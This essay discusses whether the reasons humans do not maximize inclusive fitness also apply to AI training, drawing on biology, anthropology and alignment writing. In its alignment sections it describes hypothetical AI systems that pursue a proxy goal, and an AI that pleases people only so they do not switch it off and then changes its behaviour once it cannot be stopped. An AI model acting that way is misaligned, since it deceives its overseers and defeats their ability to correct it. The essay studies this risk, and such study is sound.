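# Why humans do not maximize inclusive fitness, and whether the same causes operate in AI training

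## The argument from human evolution to AI, and how to test it

Natural selection makes some genes more common over the generations because the organisms that carry them leave more copies behind. It shaped the human brain over millions of years, yet people generally do not want to spread their genes. They want food, sex, company, status, comfort and very often children as ends in themselves, even when pursuing them does not spread their genes, as when they have sex with a condom. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have long treated this mismatch as a warning that training an AI for a goal may likewise produce an AI that wants something else.

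How seriously to take the warning depends on why humans do not maximize inclusive fitness, and on whether the same causes operate when a company trains a neural network. There are at least five candidate causes, and some are more relevant to AI than others.

### What selection favours, and what training does

Biologists measure what selection favours by inclusive fitness: an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through the extra offspring it enables relatives to have. W. D. Hamilton worked out the idea in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives at a cost to themselves. A gene that disposes its carrier to help will spread, by Hamilton's rule, when

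*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a given gene in the helper is also in the relative because both inherited it from the same recent ancestor.

For example, a woman might spend years helping to feed her sister's family, and so have one child fewer while her sister raises three more. For full sisters *r* is 1/2, so *rb* is 1.5. This is more than the one child she gives up, so the gene behind the help spreads. Counting copies of the gene gives the same result. The woman would have had a 1/2 chance of passing the gene to the missing child, so helping loses half a copy on average. Her sister has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene and, if she does, a 1/2 chance of passing it to each child, so three extra children add 3 × 1/4, or three quarters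 of a copy. The net gain is a quarter of a copy. If the two were half-sisters, *r* would be 1/4 and *rb* would be 0.75, so the gene would become less common. The calculation includes only the extra children, not those the sister would have had anyway.

The rule predicts which genes spread but doesn't describe what anyone thinks or feels. Neither sister has to know what a gene is, and a gene that merely makes people fond of those they grew up with could be enough to make one help the other.

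In AI training, the process to compare with natural selection is usually gradient descent. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions or more of them. Developers typically start from random weights, run the network on examples and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone grew slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with fresh examples. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, its output is the weight times the input, and the right output for an input of 2 is 6. If the weight is 2, the output is 4 and the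 loss, measured as the squared error, is also 4. The slope is −8, so increasing the weight lowers the loss. A step of 0.05 times the slope raises the weight to 2.4, which brings the output to 4.8 and the loss down to 1.44. Ten such steps bring the weight within a hundredth of 3, where the loss is zero. Reinforcement learning replaces right answers with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and commonly uses the same kind of small step to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

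Developers choose the examples and the scoring rule, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Nobody writes a goal into the network at any stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, see this as the main similarity to evolution. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes both processes as optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. The page also lists many differences.

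### The argument and its versions

Different writers put the evolution argument differently, but most versions draw on these steps:

1. Over a very long time, natural selection favoured genes by one criterion, inclusive fitness.
2. It produced humans, who reason, plan and pursue goals.
3. Inclusive fitness is not among those goals. Humans pursue proxies, things such as sweet food and sex that went along with fitness in ancestral conditions.
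4. As human abilities grew, the pursuit of these proxies and the spread of genes came further apart.
5. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that led to 3 and 4.
6. So training an AI for a goal may produce an AI that wants something else, and the mismatch may show itself only once the AI has become more capable.

(A separate argument, which Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace to Dan Hendrycks, holds that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and acquire selfish drives that way. Nothing in the steps above requires that.)

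The argument was circulating before anyone stated it carefully. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) mentions an earlier literature on "optimization daemons", a term that came out of discussions of humans and evolution, and offers drier terms instead. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, although the person who designed it was one. Gradient descent is a "base optimizer" because it searches through possible weights. If it finds a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a "mesa-optimizer" (from the Greek for "below"), and its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores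 in training.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection has already tested. Human brains also search for plans, so they can come up with behaviour that is new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers or deciding to have no children. For the AI case, they describe an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, the agent may go to the door, or it may go just as competently to the red objects. This thought experiment supports a modest claim, that a trained optimizer can have the wrong objective and still score perfectly in training. In a footnote, they say that they do not expect the evolution analogy to "live up to intense scrutiny" and call it evocative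 and, to some extent, an existence proof.

Yudkowsky put far more weight on it three years later. In item 16 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, he says that even hard training on an exact loss function does not create an inner pursuit of that loss function, and that this is what happened "in the only case we know about". He also expects it to happen again on theoretical grounds, because the first solutions a limited search finds will behave well enough without having the right goal inside. In item 21 he explains why abilities should carry over to new situations better than goals do. False beliefs lead to failed predictions in any environment and so get corrected, but nothing similar corrects a goal that agrees with the training objective on the training cases and departs from it elsewhere. He concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment,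 as when humans reached the Moon with brains that selection had tuned on the savannah, but without any concern for the fitness that selection had rewarded.

In the same year, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* called this a "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI begins to work well in domains far from its training while its good behaviour fails to carry over. Soares writes that human ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not have done either for the sake of fitness because they were incapable of the reasoning. Modern humans can reason about fitness, but this has not changed what they want, and they invented condoms. They are keen to have truer beliefs, but they do not ask to have their enjoyment of food replaced with a calculation about descendants. In Soares's view, many different training histories converge on good reasoning, but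 the goals that reasoning serves can differ.

The 2025 book presents the argument to general readers and adds that even someone who knows in detail what a mind's training rewarded may be unable to predict what it will end up wanting. The blog post *And it was surprisingly good* recounts the book's example: humans crave ice cream, but an alien who knew which nutrients their ancestors needed might have expected them to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes.

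These versions of the argument rely on the comparison to different degrees. Hubinger and colleagues need only steps 1 to 3 and a cautious "may" in step 6. Yudkowsky and Soares also need step 4, and they need step 5 to be strong enough to support a forecast. Yudkowsky defends the forecast by saying that there is no better evidence, because humans are the one observed case of an outer optimization process producing an inner general intelligence. In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the pessimist makes the same claim after promising empirical evidence, which disappoints the optimist because she had hoped for evidence about AI.

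Both have a point. When an event has happened only once, one case is better than none, but we can't tell from a single case which of its features mattered. Human evolution involved genes, sex, brains that learn, language, farming and much else, all at once. The claim that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that led to the mismatch has very little content until someone names those respects.

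### Three gaps and five drivers

"Humans do not maximize inclusive fitness" runs together three claims, and a cause of one need not be a cause of the others.

Humans do not want inclusive fitness as such, whether or not their behaviour promotes it. This can be called the motivational gap. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates it with an imagined medical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps its personality and never falls ill. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would be delighted with the treatment once it had proved safe, even though it would end their genetic line. This is a guess about people's reactions, but it is hard to imagine many parents refusing in order to preserve the DNA.

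The behavioural gap is the difference between the number of descendants humans leave and the larger number they could leave, given their means. According to the same page, sperm banks pay their donors, whereas a man intent on spreading his genes would gladly pay to donate. Most tyrants had the power to father thousands of children but never tried to.

The behavioural and motivational gaps can each exist without the other. Someone who wanted only to spread his genes but was bad at it would show a behavioural gap and no motivational one. A forager 100,000 years ago may have shown only a motivational gap, spreading his genes about as well as his circumstances allowed without knowing he had them. Hubinger and colleagues make the corresponding distinction for AI between the objective a system actually uses in its search and its "behavioural objective", the one an observer would infer from what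 it does.

Another claim is that the gap widened as human abilities grew. This has to be a claim about behaviour, because humans never had a motive to maximize fitness that could have weakened. In the MIRI list, the break with fitness comes late. By Yudkowsky's rough dating, farming arrived some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in abilities, and even farming did not break the link to fitness. The link broke later, during a burst of technology that included contraception and was very fast by the standards of natural selection. This is the most worrying of the three claims for AI safety, because it describes a system that passes its tests for a long time and then stops doing what its designers expected. Some writers dispute it because they think humans have served their genes rather well, and others because they doubt that evolution has an objective to depart from.

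Five causes are often proposed for the human divergence. The first is the changed environment. People now live among foods, drugs and contraceptives that did not exist when their tastes evolved, so the same tastes lead to different results. The second is the genome bottleneck, meaning that a genome's small capacity limits what evolution can specify about an adult brain, including its goals. The third is learning from reward within one lifetime. On this view, selection supplied only innate rewards and a brain that learns, and each person's goals then grew out of what that brain found rewarding. The fourth is cultural evolution, the change over time in beliefs, skills and norms that people copy from one another, which can spread a way of life that does not help its adopters pass on their genes. The fifth is speed. Selection needs many generations to correct a trait that no longer helps reproduction,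 and human surroundings have been changing faster than that.

Yudkowsky's item on the late break mentions four of these in two paragraphs. He names contraception, the growing influence of culture and the slowness of selection as part of what happened, and he mentions the bottleneck only to predict that critics will use it to dismiss the comparison. The item leaves out only learning within a lifetime, which several of his critics make central to their arguments.

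### Three ways of lining up the two sides

Asking whether AI training has a counterpart to the genome, for example, assumes a view of which parts of the human case correspond to which parts of the AI case. Three such views are in use.

| Human side | Selection as gradient descent | Selection as the developers' work | Selection as training, lifetime as running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | gradient descent | developers who write the code and the rewards | gradient descent |
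| Genome | the network's weights | training code and reward function | the network's weights |
| Learning in one lifetime | no separate match | the training run | what the model picks up while it runs |
| Adult human | the trained network | the trained network | the model partway through a task |

Hubinger and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares all begin by comparing natural selection to gradient descent. Both are outer processes that keep what scores well, and both can produce something with aims of its own. Buckman gives the comparison some mathematical support in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, arguing that, under a handful of assumptions, the expected change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness, so gradient descent computes directly what selection approximates by trial and error. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply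 to the 2025 book, uses dog breeding as its main example instead, because breeders, like AI developers and unlike nature, decide which behaviour to reward and in what surroundings.

Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, compares natural selection to AI developers. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), the genome corresponds to the code with which programmers train an agent, and a human lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run. The evolutionary process itself then has almost no counterpart, except perhaps an automated search over a few settings. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a minor deity called Ev, who stands for the programmer. Ev designs a brain that learns, gives it innate drives such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar, tests it in Africa 100,000 years ago, and returns in 2025 to see what became of it. *Natural selection vs gradient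 descent*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what each process adjusts. Selection sets the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, whereas AI developers choose all three before gradient descent begins.

The remaining view starts from the fact that language models have a second way of learning, called in-context learning. A trained model given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt will often do the next one correctly, without any change to its weights. If training corresponds to evolution, in-context learning most naturally corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime. Few writers have developed this idea at length. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* gives it one clause, in a list of parallels that it describes as more tenuous.

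The choice of comparison determines what counts as the AI counterpart of the human liking for sugar. If selection is compared to gradient descent, the counterpart is a goal that training left in a network. If selection is compared to the developers, it is a line in the reward function, which somebody wrote deliberately and could have written differently. On the in-context view, it is a disposition in the weights that steers what a model comes to aim at during a long task. The same biological fact therefore leads to three different predictions about AI, and people who have not settled which comparison they are making often talk past each other about whether a counterpart exists.

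### Three questions for each driver

There are three questions to ask about each driver. First, how much of the human divergence does it explain, and which of the three gaps? Second, does AI training contain a counterpart, meaning a feature that plays the same causal role, and under which mapping between evolution and AI training? Third, does the argument about AI depend on this driver?

The cause that did most to separate humans from fitness is not necessarily the one the argument depends on. Effective contraception, for example, is clearly a major reason why sex now leads to so few children. If nobody had invented it, people would have larger families and the behavioural gap would be smaller. But they would still want sex, affection and children, and they would still have no interest in the frequency of their genes, so step 3 of the argument would be just as true. Contraception is therefore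 only an illustration for the version of the argument that runs from the motivational gap to "an AI may not want what it was trained for". The version that predicts a widening gap as AI grows more capable does depend on something having the effect that contraception had.

We can test the argument by removing a driver from the human story, and then from the AI story, and checking which steps still hold. If a driver has no counterpart in training, the argument loses any support that driver gave it, but another driver may be sufficient by itself. The agent in the maze has no genome, culture or ancestors, yet it can still end up chasing red objects because its training rewards never distinguished them from doors. Someone arguing only that training can instil the wrong goal could therefore concede a great deal about the peculiarities of human evolution without weakening their case. Yudkowsky cannot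 concede as much, because he uses humans as his one data point about what happens when an optimization process produces general intelligence. If a cause that was decisive for humans is absent from training, that data point is no longer about the kind of process that produces AI.

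## Whether humans diverged, from what, and how far

Asking why humans diverged from fitness assumes that they did. Kaj Sotala, who has written on AI risk and psychology, doubts this because he thinks evolution never targeted fitness, so humans had nothing to diverge from. Jacob Cannell, another critic of the evolution argument, doubts it because he thinks humans have served evolution's objective better than almost any other species. Anthropologists, for other reasons, have tried to measure how close people in societies without modern medicine or contraception come to leaving as many descendants as they could.

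### A target or a measure

The central example in Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* is a breeder who likes pale moths and owns 100 of them. One gene controls the moths' colour. It comes in two variants, or alleles, light and dark, and every moth carries two copies of the gene. The breeder picks the moths that look pale enough, and each contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation, each of which carries one copy of the gene.

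| Moth's two copies | Moths | Chosen to breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light, light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| light, dark | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| dark, dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The moths started with 120 copies of the light allele and 80 of the dark one. Fitness, the number of copies passed on divided by the number at the start, is 45 for the light allele and 32.5 for the dark one, and the light allele's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder chose pale moths without considering fitness, so the two fitness values only measure how strongly the breeder favoured one colour over the other. Since the equations are the same if birds do the choosing, Sotala concludes that natural selection also selects for particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it does so.

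The traits that selection favours keep changing. In England, selection favoured pale peppered moths until factory soot blackened the cities, then dark ones until the pollution fell, then pale ones again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Sotala cites a textbook example from Futuyma and Kirkpatrick in which some fruiting bushes evolve trunks and kill their neighbours by shading them. A trunk is an advantage while trees are rare. Once every plant has one, they all shade each other, put energy into wood and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

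Sotala draws the opposite of the usual lesson for AI. Selection favoured people who cared for their children, and people still do, even though their abilities have grown enormously. He thinks training an AI on one fixed criterion is closer to this kind of selection than to "optimizing humans for fitness", so the AI might keep its goal at least as well as humans have kept theirs. He offers this as weak evidence and would rather see people argue about AI directly.

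In a long comment under the post, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, accepts most of its biology but not its inference. His answer to the moth example concerns the direction of causation. A breeder could draw a colour from a hat and then decide which moths reproduce, so that fitness lines up with that colour. In the wild, the environment is the arbitrary part, and the favoured colour is whichever one helps moths survive and reproduce there. Gao seems to be right about this. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured pale moths could not have predicted what soot would do to them, but someone who knew that selection favours whatever gets copied could have. Nobody holds fitness as a goal, but it is the description of what selection favours that stays true when the surroundings change. The claim that selection used one criterion has to mean only this for the evolution argument to work.

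Gao also denies that shifts in which traits are favored set evolution apart from AI training, since they also occur in reinforcement learning among competing programs. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, might earn reward early in training for a tactic that beats weak opponents, then stop earning it when the opponents learn to defend. Sotala replies that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout. He compares evolution to a trainer who rewards wins until the program wins consistently, then rewards losses, then wins again. He bases this on bacteria that evolve a toxin and its antidote, lose the toxin once every survivor is immune, then lose the antidote once none make the toxin, which leaves them vulnerable to it again. This comparison seems to be at the wrong level, because making a toxin is a tactic, while the equivalent of winning is leaving copies. Sotala's stronger point is that AlphaGo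 could aim at winning from the start, whereas no animal could aim at fitness, so selection had to work through a mixture of more and less direct motives. That is a real difference, but it bears on why humans lack the goal, not on whether selection had a criterion.

### Infanticide and the date of the break

Sotala also disputes the timing. Yudkowsky dates the break with fitness to the recent burst of technology that included contraception. According to Sotala, people limited their families long before that, by killing newborns or failing to care for them. He cites figures from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of the ethnographic record. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of roughly a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded in one study ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Foragers generally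 had fewer children than farmers, because small children are a burden when travelling on foot, while farmers' children can soon work. Sotala infers that humans evolved a way of weighing children against other things, that its results vary with conditions, and that it still operates. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, so 78% had children or wanted them.

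These cases show that the desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby dies unless somebody wants to keep it alive. Foragers may still have left as many descendants as they could. A mother who cannot carry and feed two small children may lose both if she tries, so abandoning a newborn can leave her with more surviving children. Counts of infanticide alone can't show whether it did.

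Gao agrees that humans still have the drives they were selected for, but says the argument never required a new drive to appear. The old drives persist while their results change, and he expects the same of an AI. If a system pleased people because that kept them from switching it off, and its underlying drive was for something else, then that drive was there all along and only the behaviour will change when people can no longer switch it off. Sotala accepts that a goal trained in one setting may lead somewhere unintended in another. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives strong reason to expect an AI to depart from its intended goal so far that nobody would recognise it. Gao responds that he only ever meant the weaker claim, and that it is enough to justify the worry. By this point they no longer disagree much about evolution, but they still disagree about how large a departure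 the human case should lead anyone to expect, so it matters how large the human departure was.

### What biologists mean by maximizing

Biologists often describe organisms as maximizing fitness. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, report that for some decades most biologists interested in design have agreed that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. Grafen has spent much of his career trying to give this "as if" a formal basis by linking the equations for changing gene frequencies to the mathematics of an individual choosing its best available option. Such a link would let biologists who see selection at work reason about an animal as though it were choosing.

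In this theory, "maximum" means the best an individual can do given what the others do, so all of them may be at a maximum and still do badly. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends thinking of a rare mutant in a population that already follows some strategy. The strategy is stable, and each individual is at its maximum, if no mutant spreads better against the strategy than the strategy spreads against itself. Futuyma and Kirkpatrick's trees are an example. A lone bush among trees would die in the shade, even though every plant would bear more fruit if they had all stayed bushes.

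There are serious objections to the general claim. Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson argue that inclusive fitness exists only in special cases, because it requires the effects of separate individuals' actions to add up. Hamilton's method credits offspring to the individuals that caused them to exist, rather than to the parent that produced them. Suppose two helpers save four chicks by driving a predator from a nest, and neither could have done it alone. Each made a difference of four chicks, but there are only four to credit. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology, concedes in *The inclusive fitness controversy* that the critics are right about this assumption. Inclusive fitness also requires each contribution to depend on the genes of the individual that acts, not on those of the one that benefits. Samir Okasha, another philosopher, doubts that selection tends towards maximization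 in general, partly because a trait's success often depends on how common it is, as with the trees.

Levin and Grafen grant the technical difficulties but defend inclusive fitness as an approximation that field biologists cannot do without. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* defends it similarly against recent papers by Fromhage and colleagues, who say that it fails to predict what organisms do. These defences do not imply that organisms want fitness. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* describes a view many theorists accept, that selection changes gene frequencies while apparent purpose is found in whole organisms. Because inclusive fitness is only an approximate standard for judging behaviour, a family size slightly below a calculated optimum is poor evidence of divergence.

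### Counting people or asking what they want

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell judges whether humans diverged from evolution's objective by results. He takes that objective to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans, and by this measure he puts humans more than ten thousand times higher than a typical great ape species. Given that result, he thinks it is a mistake to complain that people don't consciously pursue fitness. He would count it as a real failure if humans had become intelligent enough to stop reproducing and had gone extinct. If that were common, he argues, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species, and they haven't. The lack of ruins would be better evidence if human-like intelligence had arisen often, but as far as anyone knows, it arose only once.

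Several commenters object that selection doesn't act on that score, because it favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. One of them, TekhneMakre, imagines a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. In a habitat with limited room, the gene spreads until everyone has it, even if the species shrinks or dies out as a result. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear even though it helped the species. Cannell answers that species and local groups also replicate and compete, which keeps such harmful genes in check. TekhneMakre accepts that this happens but thinks nearly all selection is between genes within a species. TekhneMakre adds that no search can ever count as having gone wrong if we look at an extreme outcome and then declare that the search was for that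 outcome all along.

Population size is a poor guide to motives for another reason. If everyone in a full habitat cared only about spreading their genes, the population would still stay level, because the habitat could not feed more people. People who merely liked children, by contrast, would multiply rapidly if they learned to farm and prevent infection. Growth on that scale mostly depends on how many people the environment can support and how many children die.

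*A lot of people want kids*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, looks at what people want. It gives the examples of parents who welcome DNA-free children and sperm banks that must pay their donors, and also considers the person who insists on caring about genes. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few such people may exist, but suspect that many who try to have as many descendants as possible are trying to beat the competition, and would compete just as eagerly over DNA-free children if everyone else had them. Cannell's best examples, the old nobility with its talk of bloodlines and the command to "be fruitful and multiply", seem open to the same reply. For example, a duke who wanted heirs to carry on his name and hold his land had a goal that was close to fitness but different from it.

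Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. A woman with eight healthy children adds to the success that Cannell counts, but if she would gladly have had their DNA replaced to protect them from disease, she also shows the full motivational gap. The sperm-bank example concerns the behavioural gap, but it only works in a world that has sperm banks. The two sides do conflict over the future. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people have so far always accepted technologies that give them more of what they like, even when they pass on fewer of their genes as a result, and they expect this to continue. Cannell thinks it circular to support one prediction of disaster with another, and he has a point, since nobody has yet been offered a child without DNA.

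### Family size without modern technology

The ornithologist David Lack gave this question its standard form in the 1940s, when he proposed that birds lay the number of eggs from which they can raise the most young, because food runs short if they lay more and they miss a chance to raise more if they lay fewer. Researchers can test this by moving hatchlings between nests. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) describes mixed results, with parents given extra young often raising more than they otherwise would have. Kestrels with an enlarged brood raise more young that season, but they are more likely to die and so raise fewer over a lifetime. Lack's calculation left out this risk to the parents, which is one reason birds may lay fewer eggs than it predicts.

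Nobody can move human babies between families for an experiment, so anthropologists compare mothers with one another. The best-known study to find people close to an optimum is Nicholas Blurton Jones's 1986 study of the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari. Children born soon after an older sibling were much more likely to die, and he calculated that women would raise the most children by having a baby roughly every four years, which was about what they did. The women had their own reasons for spacing births. *Inter-birth intervals* (Blurton Jones, 2016) opens with a !Kung saying that a woman who has one baby straight after another has "a permanent backache".

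Later work on the !Kung made the result look less certain. Pennington and Harpending (1988), in *Fitness and fertility among Kalahari !Kung*, modelled how several features of the environment can combine to produce different patterns of births and child deaths. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that studies comparing women's total births with their children's survival have not found the expected trade-off in hunter-gatherers, even among the !Kung. A short gap between births can still kill an infant, because a mother usually stops breastfeeding when she becomes pregnant again, but that doesn't mean having many siblings is dangerous. Draper and Hames found that !Kung with more siblings went on to have more children, perhaps because siblings share food and help with childcare. In *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*, Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell mention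 Henry Harpending's suggestion that sexually transmitted infections, which spread as herders moved into the area in the 1950s, may explain why the !Kung population had stopped growing. If so, infertility may have caused some of the long gaps between births.

Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado asked the same question about the Ache and got a different answer. Shorter gaps between births were again associated with more infant and child deaths, after controlling for the mother's age and weight and the early death of the previous baby, but the effect was weak. Blurton Jones and colleagues report that, on Hill and Hurtado's figures, the best interval was much shorter than the one Ache women had. The Ache averaged about eight births per woman, so even one of the most fertile forager groups on record appears to have fallen short of the calculated maximum.

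Hill and Hurtado found a much better fit for the age at which Ache women started having children. A girl who waits grows heavier, and heavier women have their next baby sooner, but waiting uses up fertile years and she might die first. A calculation balancing these effects predicted an age close to the observed 17.5 years, though it also predicted that Ache women would be heavier at that age than they were. With !Kung data on weight and mortality, it gave 19, which again matched. Hill and Hurtado think helpers may explain why the harm from close births is so hard to detect. A grandmother does most good by helping the daughter who has had too many children too quickly, and her help keeps that harm from showing up in the records.

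The largest study, Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson's *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (2012), found the widest shortfall. It analysed 163,827 births to 101,195 mothers in 27 countries of sub-Saharan Africa. Across the sample, 5.9 children lived to the age of five for every one who died. Each additional birth to a mother lowered each child's odds of survival by 14%, after adjustment for her age, height, schooling, wealth and other circumstances. This reduction is substantial, but it does little to make small families optimal. A mother of six whose children have average odds can expect about 5.1 of them to survive. A seventh birth lowers each child's odds from 5.9 to 1 to about 5.1 to 1, but still raises the expected number of survivors to 5.8. With these figures, the expected number keeps rising until about the sixteenth birth.

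Lawson and colleagues' own model gives similar numbers. In Mali, the country with the highest child mortality, the predicted optimum was around 14 births for tall, educated, wealthy women in towns and around 19 for short, uneducated, poor women in the countryside. National averages in the 27 countries ran from 3.3 to 7.3 births per woman, and fewer than one mother in twenty had more than ten. The highest predictions are therefore extrapolations, and the researchers think the number of surviving children would more likely level off than peak and fall. They know of only one study that found women at the optimum, which reported that 83% of Dogon women in Mali were maximizing the number of their children who reached age ten. In that small sample, each extra child in the family raised the odds of a child's death by 26%.

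Lawson and colleagues read the African figures mainly as a sign that the model leaves out drawbacks of having more offspring, as the first kestrel calculation did, rather than as proof that people had strayed far from maximizing fitness before modern technology reached them. A child who reaches five still has to grow up, marry and have children, and brothers who must divide their father's land or herds can reduce one another's chances of doing so. Pregnancy also uses up the mother's reserves. The surveys included only living mothers, so they missed the children of women who died in childbirth. Lawson and colleagues add that these drawbacks would have to be considerable to close the gap, and that the modern African populations in the surveys may differ substantially from ancestral ones.

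There may be no single optimum to compare human behaviour with. Haig (2014), in *Interbirth intervals*, uses simple models to show that selection generally favours a longer wait for the next baby when it acts on genes expressed in the infant than when it acts on genes expressed in the mother. This is because the infant gets all the benefit of more milk and care, while the mother is equally related to both children. A spacing that looks too long for the mother's fitness might be a compromise between her optimum and the infant's.

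### Executing adaptations

On either reading, nobody in these studies was doing the calculation. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder argue that a woman's energy reserves probably regulated births in such societies more than any plan about family size did. Undernourishment, heavy work and prolonged breastfeeding all make conception less likely. Whether or not a woman wants another child, this response helps her avoid pregnancies that would endanger her and the children she already has.

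Around 1990, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness. Adaptations are mechanisms that spread because of what they did in past environments. Examples include appetites, fears, fondness for one's own children and hormonal responses to hunger. These mechanisms respond to cues that used to go with reproductive success, even if the cues no longer do. Nothing in the organism checks whether the resulting behaviour increases fitness. Selection removed the variants that did worse, but it did so over many generations and only in the environments that actually occurred.

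This account explains how the Ache could come so close to the calculated optimum for age at first birth without anyone aiming at it. It also reconciles much of what Sotala and Gao say. People still execute the adaptations they were selected for, as Sotala insists, but no adaptation contains the goal of fitness, and Gao's argument requires only that. The account doesn't predict how badly adaptations fail when conditions change, because that depends on which cues they use and what happens to those cues.

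The motivational gap existed before modern conditions and, as far as anyone can tell, was complete. Nobody could have wanted to spread genes before anyone knew of them, and the closest things people could want, such as heirs, kin and lineage, are proxies. The behavioural gap is much less certain. Ache birth intervals and African family sizes fall short of the calculated optima, but the calculations probably omit some drawbacks of having more children, and the !Kung evidence is disputed. Some foragers were doing much more than replacing themselves. Blurton Jones (2024), in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology*, gives 6.1 births per woman for the Hadza of Tanzania and growth of 1.4% to 1.6% a year in the later twentieth century, fast enough to double their number in under 50 years. There is also no sign here that the behavioural gap widened as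 human abilities grew, since farmers had far more technology than foragers and typically had more children.

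## Sweet food, contraception and the changed environment

The changed environment is probably the most familiar explanation of why humans don't maximize fitness. Some animals happen to like something that accompanies a benefit, such as a sweet taste that accompanies energy. They leave more descendants than the others, so the liking spreads. It persists even after the environment changes and sweetness no longer accompanies energy.

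Suppose an animal eats one item at each meal and always chooses the sweetest. The menus below use invented numbers, with sweetness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Menu | Food | Sweetness | Energy (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Leaves | 5 | 20 |
| Old | Roots | 15 | 80 |
| Old | Ripe fruit | 45 | 150 |
| New | Bread | 10 | 250 |
| New | Milk | 15 | 120 |
| New | Diet cola | 50 | 1 |

The animal chooses fruit, the item with the most energy, from the old menu and diet cola, the item with the least, from the new one. It applies the same rule correctly both times.

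A second hypothetical animal senses energy and always chooses the item with the most. It also eats fruit from the old menu, so the two animals do equally well there and selection can't favour either. They differ only on the new menu, where the second animal eats bread. If one meal in fifty had always come from the new menu, the sweetness-seeker would have averaged 147 kcal a meal and the energy-seeker 152. Selection could have acted on that difference of about 3%.

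The link between sweet taste and fitness can break in more than one place. Diet cola tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. The sweetness of ordinary cola is an accurate sign of energy, but extra energy does little for the fitness of someone who already has enough to eat.

### Sweetness, sugar and overeating

*Taste of Modern Diets* (Teo, Tso and colleagues, 2021) tested how well taste still predicts what is in food by comparing a trained panel's taste ratings with the nutrients in 263 common Singaporean foods. The correlation between sweetness and sugar was 0.72 among the 72 unprocessed foods and 0.42 among the 109 ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products with ingredients that home cooks don't use. Squaring these correlations shows that sweetness accounts for about half of the variation in sugar among the unprocessed foods, but less than a fifth among the ultra-processed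 ones. One likely reason is that manufacturers can replace sugar with low- or zero-calorie sweeteners.

So the link is weaker, but it still exists. Teo and colleagues conclude that taste signals nutrients at every degree of processing, and the correlations for salt and fat were higher in ultra-processed foods than in unprocessed ones. Sweetness is also a poor guide to energy. Earlier studies of American, Australian and Malaysian diets found that a food's energy content correlated with how fatty it tasted, not how sweet. In Singapore, people who consumed the most energy got a larger share of it from savoury, fatty dishes than light eaters did. The usual story about sweetness and calories is therefore a simplification, although the mechanism it illustrates is real.

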